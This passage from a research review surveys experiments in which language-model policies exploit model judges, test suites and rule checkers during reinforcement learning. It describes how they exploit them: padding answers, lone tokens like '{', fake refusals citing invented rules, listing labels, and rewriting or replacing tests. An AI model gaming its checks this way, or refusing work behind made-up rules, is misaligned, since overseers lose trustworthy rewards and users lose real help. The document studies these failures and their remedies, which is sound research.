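| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight went to criteria for whether something is present, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, and less than 9% went to criteria about errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should mention is easier than listing every way an answer could mislead or ramble. During training, responses grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. The policy satisfied more of the presence criteria (42.5%, up from 27.6%) and slightly fewer of the criteria about errors or unwanted content (49.6%, down from 51.6%). These are correlations,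 and the researchers did not test the explanation by training on rebalanced rubrics.

The size of the decline depends partly on the panel's instructions. The rubric-free prompt told the panel to rate conciseness and count false claims, so it penalized the faults that the rubrics had neglected. On HealthBench prompts, whose rubrics put more weight on faults, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points, from 4.64 to 4.41.

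Overall quality, as rated by GPT-5.4, fell less with the stronger judge. In medicine, it fell 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell 1.65 points with the weak judge and 0.31 with the strong one. A program that applied these rubrics perfectly would have rewarded the same long answers, so the drop that remained with the strong judge is not evidence against model judges as such. The long answers resemble the padding that Arunkumar and colleagues saw with their hand-written sufficiency proxy.

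### When the gold judge is fooled too

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked whether judges that reason before scoring are harder to exploit. Their gold judge, GPT-OSS-120B, rated responses to general user requests from 0 to 9, and they trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce its ratings. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others first wrote out their reasoning, which they had learned to do by imitating the gold judge. The researchers then trained three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters against the judges for up to 1,200 steps, by default without a KL penalty.

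Every policy trained against a non-reasoning judge ended up exploiting it. The training judge gave most of them the highest possible score while the gold judge's score fell. With larger judges, the decline started later and from a higher peak, but it still happened with a 14-billion-parameter judge. A KL penalty did not prevent it.

With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold score also rose, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply. On a plot, this looks like the most successful training in the study.

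The researchers examined 100 outputs of a Llama-3.1-8B policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge and found the same strategy throughout. The policy refused the user's request, made up a rule that forbade it, and added text praising the refusal. The gold judge rated these responses highly, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against the trick.

The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that was not used in training. In the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a widely used benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred this policy's responses to the baseline model's about 90% of the time. The policy, an 8-billion-parameter model that refuses to write, therefore ranked above Gemini 2.5. The two Qwen policies did worse on the benchmark.

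The gold score is doubtful here because the training judge learned from the gold judge and may make the same mistakes. Comparing judges with similar accuracy supports this suspicion. In the table, agreement measures how closely a judge's ratings match the gold judge's, with 100 for a perfect match.

| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
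| 14B, no reasoning, with the gold judge's rubrics | 89.7 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning learned without the gold judge's examples | 86.0 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 85.9 | Rose |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 89.3 | Rose |

Copying the gold judge's reasoning, rather than agreement with the gold judge, separates the two outcomes. Liu and colleagues conclude that access to this reasoning makes a judge more effective. Access may also make an exploit of the judge more likely to work on the gold judge. Even with copying, policies trained against a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge lost gold score, though less than policies trained against its non-reasoning counterpart.

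These runs would not count as overoptimization under the usual definition. Mahmoud and colleagues also used GPT-OSS-120B as their strong judge, and it held up for about 475 steps in their medical run, which had a KL penalty. In Liu and colleagues' study, the policies needed 700 to 1,000 steps to learn to exploit it. A longer run might have found a weakness in Mahmoud and colleagues' strong judge too, although the tasks and batch sizes differ too much for a direct comparison.

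### Collapses, and judges that held up

Some policies find much simpler exploits when the judge only has to mark an answer right or wrong. In one run reported in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a 72-billion-parameter judge with access to the reference answers kept rewarding a policy whose responses had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens and contained no solution. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) trained a half-billion-parameter policy against a 30-billion-parameter judge on MATH problems, and in five of ten runs the judge wrongly accepted at least 200 of the 8,000 responses. The judge that failed in Huang and colleagues' mathematics experiments had only 1.5 billion parameters, but the failures of these larger judges suggest that size alone does not prevent exploitation.

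Fine-tuning can also repair a model judge. After Li and colleagues fine-tuned theirs to reject fake answers, none of ten runs reached the threshold, and the average number of wrongly accepted responses fell from 655 to 42. The repaired judge was as soft as before, so softness can't have caused the original to fail. Another judge, Omni-Judge, did not collapse even without repair. A search had turned up fake answers that it accepted on nearly every mathematics problem, but the small policy never produced them during training.

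Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) report a further exception in *Self Rewarding Self Improving*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression with a given value, and used a frozen copy of the same model to judge its answers. They tried four sets of instructions for the judge, and the policy learned to exploit the judge under three of them. Under the fourth and most explicit set, its progress closely followed that of a policy trained with an exact program checking the answers, and both improved by about 20%. Whether a policy learns to exploit a judge of its own size can therefore depend on the judge's instructions, at least on a task where checking an answer takes only a little arithmetic.

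Simonds and colleagues then used GPT-4o to judge a different 7-billion-parameter policy on integration problems. The policy's score on a university integration contest rose from 50% to 67%, although GPT-4o scored only 42%. They say that GPT-4o was less sensitive to its instructions and more resistant to reward hacking than the small judges. This is weaker evidence than the Countdown result, because they ended the run to save money while the policy was still improving. With more training, the policy might have found an exploit that stopped its improvement.

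### Onset and damage across the studies

Overoptimization can also start much earlier than in the rubric studies. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* calls a judge half fooled once the share of wrong answers it accepts reaches half the share it rejected before training. On grade-school mathematics without reference answers, a 1-billion-parameter judge reached that point after about 19 steps. With a 7-billion-parameter judge and the same policy, only one of four runs reached it, at step 119. In the paper's control runs, which used the true answers as the reward, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy gained 5.4 points of accuracy, whereas the average gain with any of the judges was at most 4 points.

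The onsets in the table measure different things. For the rubric studies, the onset is the step at which the gold score peaked. Steps also differ in size, because the studies used different learning rates and numbers of responses per step. A dash means there is no figure.

| Study | Judge | Policy | Gold score | Onset | Size of gap or damage | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahmoud and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini, medical rubrics | Qwen2.5-7B | HealthBench | Peak at step 200 | 1.5 points below peak at step 450 | 1 |
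| Mahmoud and colleagues | GPT-OSS-120B, medical rubrics | Qwen2.5-7B | HealthBench | Peak at step 350 | 0.3 points below peak at step 450 | 1 |
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini, medical rubrics | Qwen3-8B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Peak near step 240 | Gap grows from 29 to 44 points | 1 |
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini, science rubrics | Qwen3-8B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Peak near step 200 | 21.5 points below peak at step 600 | 1 |
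| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3, 1.7B to 14B, no reasoning | Three, 4B to 8B | GPT-OSS-120B | Later with larger judges | Severe in every run | 12 judge–policy pairs |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3, 4B and 8B, reasoning | Three, 4B to 8B | GPT-OSS-120B | Hidden; sharp rise after 700 to 1,000 steps | None visible, because the gold judge was fooled | 6 judge–policy pairs |
| *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* | OLMo-2, 1B | Qwen2.5-0.5B | True answers | Half fooled near step 19 | Wrong answers accepted: 43% to 99% | 4 |
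| *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-0.5B | True answers | Half fooled in one run, at step 119 | Wrong answers accepted: 16% to 47% | 4 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-30B, before repair | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Match with reference answer | Average passes 200 wrong acceptances near step 200 | 655 of 8,000 responses wrongly accepted | 10 |
| Simonds and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Exact program | During training, with three of four instructions | – | 4 sets of instructions |
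| Simonds and colleagues | GPT-4o | Distilled Qwen2.5-7B | Program and manual check | None before the run ended | None seen | – |

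## Training runs against test suites and rule checkers

Policies also learn to exploit test suites and hand-written rules. Several researchers have trained policies against these checkers while tracking a stricter score, and the policies earned undeserved reward in three ways: they wrote wrong code that passed weak tests, satisfied a rule without meeting the goal it stood in for, or interfered with the checker itself. The harm ranged from almost none with weak tests to near-total collapse when the policy could replace the tests. Much of that variation seems to depend on whether one trick works on every problem.

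### Wrong programs that pass weak tests

MBPP, the set of short Python problems that Plesner and colleagues also used, has about three tests per problem. A later extension, MBPP+, adds about 105 more. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* uses the two suites to measure how weak tests affect training. Some policies earned reward for passing the original tests, while the extra tests alone determined the reward for the others. Everything else was the same: the starting model (Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct), 250 training problems, 400 steps of GRPO without a KL penalty, and five random seeds. The researcher fixed the main hypotheses and the analysis before running the experiment.

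Of the responses that policies trained on the original tests wrote during training, 49.97% passed both suites and another 8.82% passed only the original one. These policies therefore earned reward for 58.79% of their responses, compared with 50.42% for the policies trained on the extra tests. Almost all of the 8.37-point difference is reward for code that fails the extra tests.

This difference nearly disappeared on 292 problems that neither group had trained on. The extra tests provided the gold score, and the policies trained on those tests scored only 0.20 points higher, with an upper bound of 0.75. The researcher had decided in advance to tolerate a loss of up to 1.5 points. The gold score should favour policies trained on the same kind of test, which makes the small gap more convincing. But training improved the held-out score by only about 2 points in either group. A loss of 0.75 points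 would be more than a third of that gain, so the experiment doesn't show that weak tests are harmless.

A correct program can fail an extra test, because some of the extra tests contain errors. The researcher therefore audited all 2,821 responses that had earned reward from the original tests but failed the extra ones. Under the audit's final rules, 47.57% contained wrong code. The others failed for reasons such as a faulty expected answer, an input that the problem did not allow, or a time limit. The share had been 68.84% under the first version of the rules, and it fell as the audit found more faulty tests. In the same experiment with two other small models, the share was 45.37% for deepseek-coder-1.3b and 62.78% for Llama-3.2-1B, although the Llama responses were audited least thoroughly.

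A capable model judge could have caught many of these errors. In an exploratory follow-up, GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro read programs by the two other small models without running them. GPT-5.6 rated a correct program above a truly wrong one about 96% of the time, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro about 89%. On programs it had written itself, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rate fell to 62%. The drop suggests that a judge's advantage over weak tests depends on which model wrote the code, but it does not show that DeepSeek-V4-Pro favours its own work, because those programs came from a different pool.

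### Why the wrong programs did not multiply

If the policies had been learning to exploit the weak tests, the wrongly rewarded share should have grown. It showed no clear change, with 14.5% of rewarded responses failing the extra tests in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. In Moya and colleagues' terms, the hacked share stayed nearly constant, so accuracy could rise along with the training reward. Runs of 800 steps with the other two models showed no growth either, though the researcher could easily have missed a four-point rise with the Llama model.

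Training on weak tests seems to have mostly selected errors that the models already made. The researcher sampled 16 solutions to each problem from the untrained model, and the original tests accepted bad solutions to largely the same problems as they did during training. The researcher also looked at 11 recurring errors, each with a typical wrong output. For nine of them, that output was at least as common among wrongly accepted programs from the untrained models as among those from the trained models.

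GRPO rewards every passing program in a group equally, so wrong programs get all of the reward only when no correct program in the group passes. With the Qwen model, this happened in 11.9% of the groups with at least one passing program, and such groups did not become more common.

A bug is also hard to reuse. Code that mishandles negative numbers may pass the weak tests for one problem, but the same bug earns no reward on a problem about sorting words. On the problem with the most persistent false positives, all 55 truly wrong programs were different. The policies also had few chances to memorize a bug that earned reward. The published counts imply 6,400 responses per run, or 800 groups of eight, so each of the 250 problems came up only about three times. These runs are good evidence that the policies did not learn a general exploit from weak tests, but weaker evidence about what would happen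 if a developer trained on the same problems dozens of times.

Training on weak tests may still do some local harm. On held-out problems whose original tests were weak, the Qwen policies trained on weak tests finished 1.6 points behind the others. But the deepseek-coder policies trained on weak tests finished 1.4 points ahead, so the effect may well be due to chance.

### A rule that checks only the labels

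A shortcut that works on every problem can spread much further. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes the cars of several trains and identifies the trains that go east. The policy has to write a general rule that explains the directions, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". Many differently written rules can be right, so the checker applies the policy's rule to the trains in the puzzle and tests whether each gets the right direction, instead of comparing the rule with a reference. A policy can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name, without finding any pattern.

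A stricter checker renames the trains and cars before it applies the rule. Suppose train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. If the checker renames them t1 and t2, the rule "trains with a red car go east" still gives the right directions. The answer "train0 goes east" fails because no train has that name anymore. Renaming therefore blocks answers that just list trains by name, and no one has to judge what counts as a real rule.

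The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps, one with each checker, and scored both runs with both checkers. With the label check as the reward, the two scores rose together until about step 250. The training reward then kept rising while the stricter score levelled off, and by step 500 the two scores were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. With the stricter check as the reward, the gap stayed near zero. There was only one run of each kind, but the runs differed only in the checker, so the label check is the likely cause of the gap.

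Measuring the label check's accuracy before training would have given no warning, because it agreed with the stricter check on the policy's early answers. Accuracy before training also gave no warning about the judge that failed in Huang and colleagues' mathematics experiments.

Helff and colleagues also tested finished models on 1,000 puzzles. GPT-5 Nano took the shortcut on 184 of the 250 hardest puzzles (74%), while the larger GPT-5 took it on only one. GPT-5 Mini never took it at its lowest reasoning setting but took it more than 80 times at its highest. In some answers, GPT-5 disguised the list as a rule by naming one particular car from each eastbound train. Across all models, more than 90% of shortcuts came from the harder half of the puzzles.

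These figures come from finished models, so they are not hacking rates from a training run. The researchers found no shortcuts in models they believe had no reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, but they could only presume how OpenAI had trained its models. Neither of the two released versions of Olmo 3 they tested took the shortcut, although Olmo 3 did have such training. Olmo 3.1, which had more of the same training, took it 13 times. Helff and colleagues' two controlled runs are therefore much better evidence that the checker caused the behaviour.

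### Hacking learned from a few examples

The largest losses occurred when the policy could affect how the checker scored its answer. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave policies an arithmetic puzzle in one file and its test in another. The policy had to combine the given numbers to reach a target and return both files. It earned reward if the returned test passed, whether it had solved the puzzle or changed one of the files to make the test pass. A separate program computed an exact gold score by checking each answer against the original puzzle.

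Access alone seldom led to hacking. Of eight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, six got better at the puzzles without learning to cheat. The other two, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat, and their gold scores levelled off.

The researchers then fine-tuned the six honest models on about 15,600 solutions by a stronger model, o4-mini, and trained them again with GRPO. When o4-mini could not solve a puzzle, it had sometimes changed the test. The researchers kept only solutions that passed the test as o4-mini returned it. Developers commonly filter solutions this way, but it did not remove the cheating. o4-mini had cheated in about 1.2% of the solutions, or fewer than 200.

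The models still almost never cheated after the fine-tuning, but Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. At the peak, they cheated in 80% to 90% of their responses, and their gold scores fell. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B cheated on 96% of puzzles. Gupta and Joshi count only these two of the six models as having hacked, since the others did so rarely or never.

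How much a model cheated depended on its starting policy. When the researchers removed the cheating solutions before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, it hardly cheated during the same reinforcement learning and solved about 78% of the puzzles. Raising the share of cheating examples could also make a model cheat when it had rarely done so before. Llama-3.2-3B had cheated on fewer than 20% of puzzles after the 1.2% mixture, but it reached about 80% after fine-tuning on 2,000 solutions of which 5% to 20% cheated. The cheating generally started sooner when the share was higher.

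The examples also influenced how the policies cheated. Qwen2.5-7B, which had seen them, almost always changed the test, while Qwen2.5-3B, which had not, instead changed the target number to one it could reach. On a different set of programming problems, a model-based monitor flagged 38% of Qwen2.5-7B's passing solutions as cheating, up from 3% before any of this training. In most of these cases the policy had written answers to the visible tests into its code, a method it had not practised on the puzzles.

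### Hacking without examples

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, gave policies access to the checker but no examples of cheating. They trained Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B on medium and hard LeetCode programming problems. The policy could supply its own version of the function that runs the tests, but the prompt did not encourage it to. They chose models from before reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards became routine in training, so that the policies would be less likely to have already learned to hack.

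Both models followed the same course with all five random seeds. Many responses replaced the tests from the first step, but most of these attempts failed because the new tests were real ones that the policy's code couldn't pass. From about step 10 to step 25, the policies mostly tried to solve the problems. They then went back to replacing the tests, but with tests that always passed. If the runs had ended at step 20, the policies would have appeared to have stopped hacking.

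At the end of training, Phi-4-mini hacked 99.9% of the test problems when it had access to the checker. Without access, it solved 1.2% of them, compared with 15.2% for a copy that never had access during training. Llama-3.2-3B hacked 78.9% with access and solved 1.9% without it, compared with 6.8% for its copy. On HumanEval, a set of easier problems, Phi-4-mini solved 57.3%, compared with 68.2% for its copy, so it had kept most of its general programming ability.

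The models returned to hacking because honest attempts earned them too little reward. When Wu and Tang replaced the hard problems with easy ones, Phi-4-mini kept solving problems and never returned to hacking, but Llama-3.2-3B still returned to it. In another test, they limited how many correct solutions could count towards each update. The lower the limit, the sooner both models returned to hacking.

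A model judge made this program harder to exploit. The researchers used Claude 4.5 Haiku to flag responses that appeared to exploit the tests, then penalized those responses. Phi-4-mini's hack rate fell from 99.9% to 31.6%, and the share of problems it solved rose from 1.2% to 8.1%. Penalizing a pattern in the policy's internal activations worked better, with a hack rate of 24.9% and 12.0% of problems solved. Restricting access from the start was more effective than either penalty, as the policy that never had access solved 15.2% of problems.

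### Test suites that the submitted code can interfere with

A policy that can't edit the tests may still be able to affect their results, because the tests run its code. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on contest problems with an incomplete test suite that left open three known ways to affect the results. The policy saw neither the tests nor any description of the weaknesses. A complete suite provided the gold score.

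The score on the incomplete suite rose to 86%, while the gold score peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%. This is a full overoptimization curve with a program as the verifier. The 37-point drop is larger than the 21.5 points that Yang and colleagues' largest policy lost against a rubric judge.

The gold score began to fall well before hacking became common. Beigi and colleagues date sustained hacking to near step 164, the first of two consecutive evaluations in which at least a quarter of responses passed the incomplete test suite but failed almost all of the full one. During the transition, more programs passed the incomplete suite but only part of the full one. Weak tests may therefore have caused some of the early decline, unlike in the MBPP experiment. This experiment used a policy about nine times larger, harder problems, and a reward that gave partial credit, and nobody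 has tested which of these differences matters.

The policy also became better at recognizing hacks as it came to rely on them. The researchers showed checkpoints of the policy a fixed set of hacked programs. At step 40, the policy's written reasoning described 82% of them as correct solutions. At step 200, it described 14% as correct and 74% as failing to solve the problem.

When the researchers closed two of the three weaknesses at about step 180, the policy switched to the third, and 60 steps later it was exploiting that weakness in 49% to 61% of its responses. Switching the reward to the complete suite worked much better, reducing hacking from 40% to 6% within 20 steps. But the policy retained the ability to hack, and when the researchers brought back the old suite after 80 steps on the complete one, hacking was common again within 22 steps.

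Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters against a test suite with the same kinds of weakness. In all four, the training pass rate rose above the pass rate on a strict checker. The researchers had told the models about the weaknesses, either in the prompt or through documents used in earlier training, so the results provide little evidence about how soon a policy would find such weaknesses on its own.

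Instructions not to cheat delayed and reduced hacking in Hu and colleagues' runs but did not prevent it. In Khalifa and colleagues' runs, a strict prohibition suppressed the hacking, but the policy stopped solving puzzles altogether. A penalty for changing the files also brought hacking below 20%, and the gold score recovered.

### Onset, growth and harm

The table has the same columns as the judge table, except that a checker column replaces the judge column. Its onsets and steps are again only roughly comparable.

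| Study | Checker | Policy | Gold score | Onset | Size of gap or damage | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* | Weak tests, about 3 per problem | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | About 105 extra tests per problem | None in 400 steps; errors present from the start | Reward 8.4 points higher; held-out loss of 0.2 points | 5 |
| *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* | Weak tests, longer training | deepseek-coder-1.3b and Llama-3.2-1B | Extra tests | None in 800 steps | No growth in wrongly rewarded share | 3 per model |
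| Helff and colleagues | Proxy rule: labels only | Olmo 3, 7B | Same check after renaming | Near step 250 | Gap of 3.5 out of 10 at step 500; gold score levels off | 1 |
| Khalifa and colleagues | Test file the policy can change | Eight models, 3B to 8B | Exact arithmetic check | During training, in two models | Gold score levels off in those two | 8 models |
| Khalifa and colleagues | Same, after fine-tuning with 1.2% cheating examples | Six models, 3B to 8B | Exact arithmetic check | Within 100 steps, in two models | 80% to 90% of responses hacked at peak; gold score falls | 6 models |
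| Wu and Tang | Test function the policy can replace | Phi-4-mini | Standard tests, no access | Near step 25, after failed attempts from the start | Solves 1.2%, against 15.2% for the control | 5 |
| Wu and Tang | Test function the policy can replace | Llama-3.2-3B | Standard tests, no access | Near step 25, after failed attempts from the start | Solves 1.9%, against 6.8% for the control | 5 |
| Beigi and colleagues | Incomplete tests that code can interfere with | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Complete test suite | Gold peak near step 100; sustained hacking near step 164 | Gold score falls from 49% to 12% | – |
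| Hu and colleagues | Tests that code can interfere with, weaknesses disclosed | Four models, 7B to 14B | Strict checker | – | Training pass rate above strict pass rate in all four | 4 models |

Programs do not consistently take longer than judges to be overoptimized in these runs. The policies with access to the test function settled on hacking near step 25, about when the smallest judge in the previous table was half fooled. The label check failed near step 250, and gold scores against rubric judges peaked between steps 200 and 350. No overoptimization appeared against the weak MBPP tests. Gupta and Joshi sort training runs by outcome and find plateaus and collapses with both kinds of verifier.

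The runs in which a policy could alter the checker are weak evidence about softness, however, because a policy that could rewrite a judge's instructions or replace its verdict could earn reward just as easily. These runs refute the idea that a program's reward is safe because a program computes it, but the failure was in the separation between the policy and its checker. Wu and Tang themselves point out that developers don't normally give a policy write access to its tests, though Khalifa and colleagues answer that others have documented such access in real training systems. The weak tests and the label check are a fairer comparison with judges, because there the policy could influence the verdict only through the quality or form of its answer.

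Developers can often fix a program's flaw completely once someone has found it. Renaming the trains removed the reward for listing them, and comparing the returned files with the originals catches every change to a test or puzzle. Model judges have been harder to repair completely. Li and colleagues' repaired judges mostly held up in training, but Gupta and Joshi report that a new search still found fake answers that such judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time. Being easier to repair is an advantage for programs only if the developer finds every flaw that the policy can reach.

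## Experiments that vary difficulty, the flaw and the starting policy

Whether a policy finds a flaw in its verifier depends on the flaw, the task and the policy. Researchers have mostly used different tasks and starting models when training against judges than when training against programs, so their reports of when overoptimization begins reflect all three factors. Several experiments vary one factor at a time, some with judges and some with programs. Changing the difficulty alone can determine whether a policy exploits a judge.

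### How often a flaw earns reward

To predict which flaw a policy will exploit first, Lyu and colleagues measure two things before training. One is the share $\hat p$ of the starting policy's responses that show a hacking pattern. The other is the false positive rate $f$, here the share of problems on which the judge accepts that pattern as a correct answer. Multiplying both by $N$, the number of responses per training step, gives the pattern's exposure:

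$$\text{exposure} = N\,\hat p\,f$$

A pattern's exposure is the expected number of rewards it earns per step at the start of training. In one run with 256 responses per step, the policy answered with a lone "{" 2.46% of the time and the judge accepted this on 69% of problems, so the exposure was 4.3. The judge accepted the bare words "Thought process:" on 86% of problems, but the policy wrote them only 0.66% of the time, so the exposure was 1.5. The policy exploited "{" first, at step 40.

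The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never produced such patterns on its own, and only 19 of its 174,760 responses showed any of the 14 known ones. The researchers therefore fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers after replacing some of these with hacking patterns, much as a few cheating examples had primed Khalifa and colleagues' models. They made each pattern 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples and rotated these shares across three versions of the policy, so a pattern's frequency was independent of how readily a judge accepted it.

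The 36 main runs used seven judges, all of which had the reference answer. Twenty-four runs paired four of the judges with all three versions of the policy, on both hard and easy problems. Nine more runs used the other three judges on hard problems, and three control runs used a policy with no planted patterns. Each run lasted 300 steps of GRPO, with the judge as the only source of reward.

Policies exploited a judge in 12 of the 36 runs, and in all 12 they first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest false positive rate in only 6 of those runs and the highest frequency in only 2. The control policy exploited nothing.

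The false positive rate alone still predicts which flaws will be exploited almost as well as exposure does. In the 24 runs with the first four judges, exposure ranked an exploited pattern above an unexploited one 97% of the time, and the false positive rate did so 94% of the time. The 12 successes are also not fully independent, because they start from only three fine-tuned policies.

### From exposure to onset

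The onset $t$ of the first exploit fell roughly in proportion to one over the exposure $x$. The fitted line, $\log t = 5.64 - 1.03 \log x$, amounts to

$$t \approx \frac{281}{x^{1.03}}$$

Onset comes near step 138 at an exposure of 2 and near step 67 at an exposure of 4. Lyu and colleagues suggest that a pattern takes hold after the policy has received a roughly fixed number of rewards for it. That number is only loosely fixed, since it ranged from 234 to 804 across the patterns that policies exploited.

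No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in the main runs, partly because they stopped at step 300. Extending the formula to an exposure of 0.5 would put the onset near step 575, although a weak pattern might die out before then. A 300-step run in which no pattern takes hold is therefore limited evidence that the verifier would remain reliable in a longer run.

The researchers also recorded predictions before ten further runs. In six of these, they planted only two patterns, which made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. They chose pairs for which ranking by exposure gave a different order from ranking by false positive rate or by frequency. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in all six runs, and each onset fell within its predicted range but earlier than the central estimate.

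In the other four runs, a rule rejected one known pattern, as a developer might to patch a flaw. Exposure correctly identified the first exploit in three of them. In the two runs where the rule blocked the pattern that a policy had exploited before, the first exploit was delayed by only 10 and 20 steps, because the policy turned to another pattern. When Beigi and colleagues closed two of the three weaknesses in a test suite, their coding policy did much the same.

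Exposure doesn't predict which exploit dominates in the end. In three of the six two-pattern runs, the policy later switched to the other pattern, which the judge accepted more often. Once most responses contain an exploit that works 69% of the time, one that works 86% of the time earns above-average reward.

### Why exploitation occurred only on hard problems

Lyu and colleagues sorted problems by difficulty by sampling eight answers to each problem from the original policy. A problem was hard if the policy solved it once or twice, and easy if the policy solved it five to seven times. The table shows how many of the three runs in each setting led to exploitation.

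| Judge | Hard problems | Easy problems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| R1-Distill-Verifier, 1.5B | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Untrained judge, 1.5B | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| xVerify, 0.5B | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The runs in each row used the same judge and the same three starting policies. The judges accepted the hacking patterns equally often on hard and easy problems, but they accepted the policy's other responses at different rates. Early in training, the three judges that policies exploited accepted about 20% of all responses to hard problems and 64% of those to easy ones.

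This matters because of the extra weight that GRPO gives to rare successes. If a judge accepts a share $q$ of the eight responses in a group, the mean reward is $q$ and the sample standard deviation is $\sqrt{8q(1-q)/7}$. An accepted response therefore has the advantage

$$A = \frac{1-q}{\sqrt{8q(1-q)/7}} = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

This is $\sqrt{3.5}$, or about 1.9, at $q = 0.20$ and $\sqrt{0.49}$, or about 0.7, at $q = 0.64$. So an exploit that gets past the judge counts more than two and a half times as much on a hard problem as on an easy one.

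This difference alone would slow exploitation on easy problems without preventing it. But exploits also fail sometimes, and each failure lowers their frequency. Averaged over successes and failures, the advantage of a pattern is proportional to

$$\frac{f - q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

R1-Distill-Verifier accepted "{" on 63% of problems. On hard problems, the average advantage of answering "{" is therefore $(0.63 - 0.20)/0.40$, or about +1.1. On easy problems it is $(0.63 - 0.64)/0.48$, or about −0.02, so "{" gets no more reward than an average attempt and training doesn't reinforce it. This helps explain why some patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 never spread on easy problems. Average advantage weighted by frequency separated exploited patterns from unexploited ones 99% of the time, slightly better than exposure did.

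Easy problems would offer less protection against a flaw that works nearly every time. At $f = 0.90$ and $q = 0.64$, the average advantage is still about +0.5, so a longer run on easy problems might have led to exploitation too. Difficulty would still matter without the division by the standard deviation, which some variants of GRPO omit, because an accepted response would then have an advantage of $1 - q$, which is 0.80 on hard problems and 0.36 on easy ones.

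One flaw in the comparison is that the hard and easy problems came from two datasets in different proportions. The researchers did not repeat the training on problems from a single dataset, but the difference in acceptance rates remained when they looked at one dataset alone.

### Old judges retested and new ones audited

Lyu and colleagues also help explain why Huang and colleagues' policy exploited a fine-tuned judge but not its untrained version. They tested the exact strings their own policies would write. The fine-tuned judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the untrained one. For "Thought process:", the rates were 61% and 37%. Huang and colleagues had averaged over many fake answers of the same kind, which hid most of this difference.

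With the untrained judge, the highest exposure passed 1.92 for only one of the three versions of the policy, which was also the only one that exploited the judge. The fine-tuned judge failed every time, although it was more accurate on ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%). The retest shows that the fine-tuned judge is easier to exploit when the policy is the same, but it can't show how Huang and colleagues' policy, which had no planted patterns, first started writing "{".

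Two larger judges released in 2026 differed just as much. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted "{" on 85% of problems. Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% and "True" on 0.4%, and it accepted none of the other 12 strings on any problem. The researchers did not train a policy against Qwen3.8-27B because its exposure would have been below 0.17. Those two strings would probably not have spread within 300 steps, but this is untested.

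A judge that rejects all 14 strings may still have other flaws. The study counts a response as a hack only if one of these patterns dominates it, so wrong solutions that contain real mathematical work don't count. Zhou's judges, which had no reference answer, accepted many wrong solutions of that kind. The evidence on exposure also comes from one small policy, on problems with integer answers. A stronger policy might find exploits that nobody planted or thought to look for.

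### Biases planted in a rubric judge

Wang and colleagues planted flaws in the judge rather than in the policy. One copy of Qwen3.5-27B scored each response against a rubric, and a second copy checked for one feature, such as self-praise. Responses with the feature earned a bonus of 0.5. The policy, Qwen3-4B, trained on the combined score, and the first copy's score served as the gold score.

The researchers tried four biases on each of two tasks and ran each setting once. The loss in the table is the difference, in percentage points, between the policy's benchmark score and that of a policy trained without any bias.

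| Task | Feature that earned the bonus | Onset | Odds ratio | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | Warm or reassuring closing | 68 | 1.02 | 4.2 |
| Medical questions | "Feel free" closing | 91 | 0.91 | 3.0 |
| Instruction following | "Empower" and related words | 116 | 1.09 | 6.0 |
| Instruction following | Three-part structure | 301 | 0.86 | 6.0 |
| Medical questions | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 11.3 |
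| Instruction following | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 9.6 |
| Medical questions | Required structure | None | – | – |
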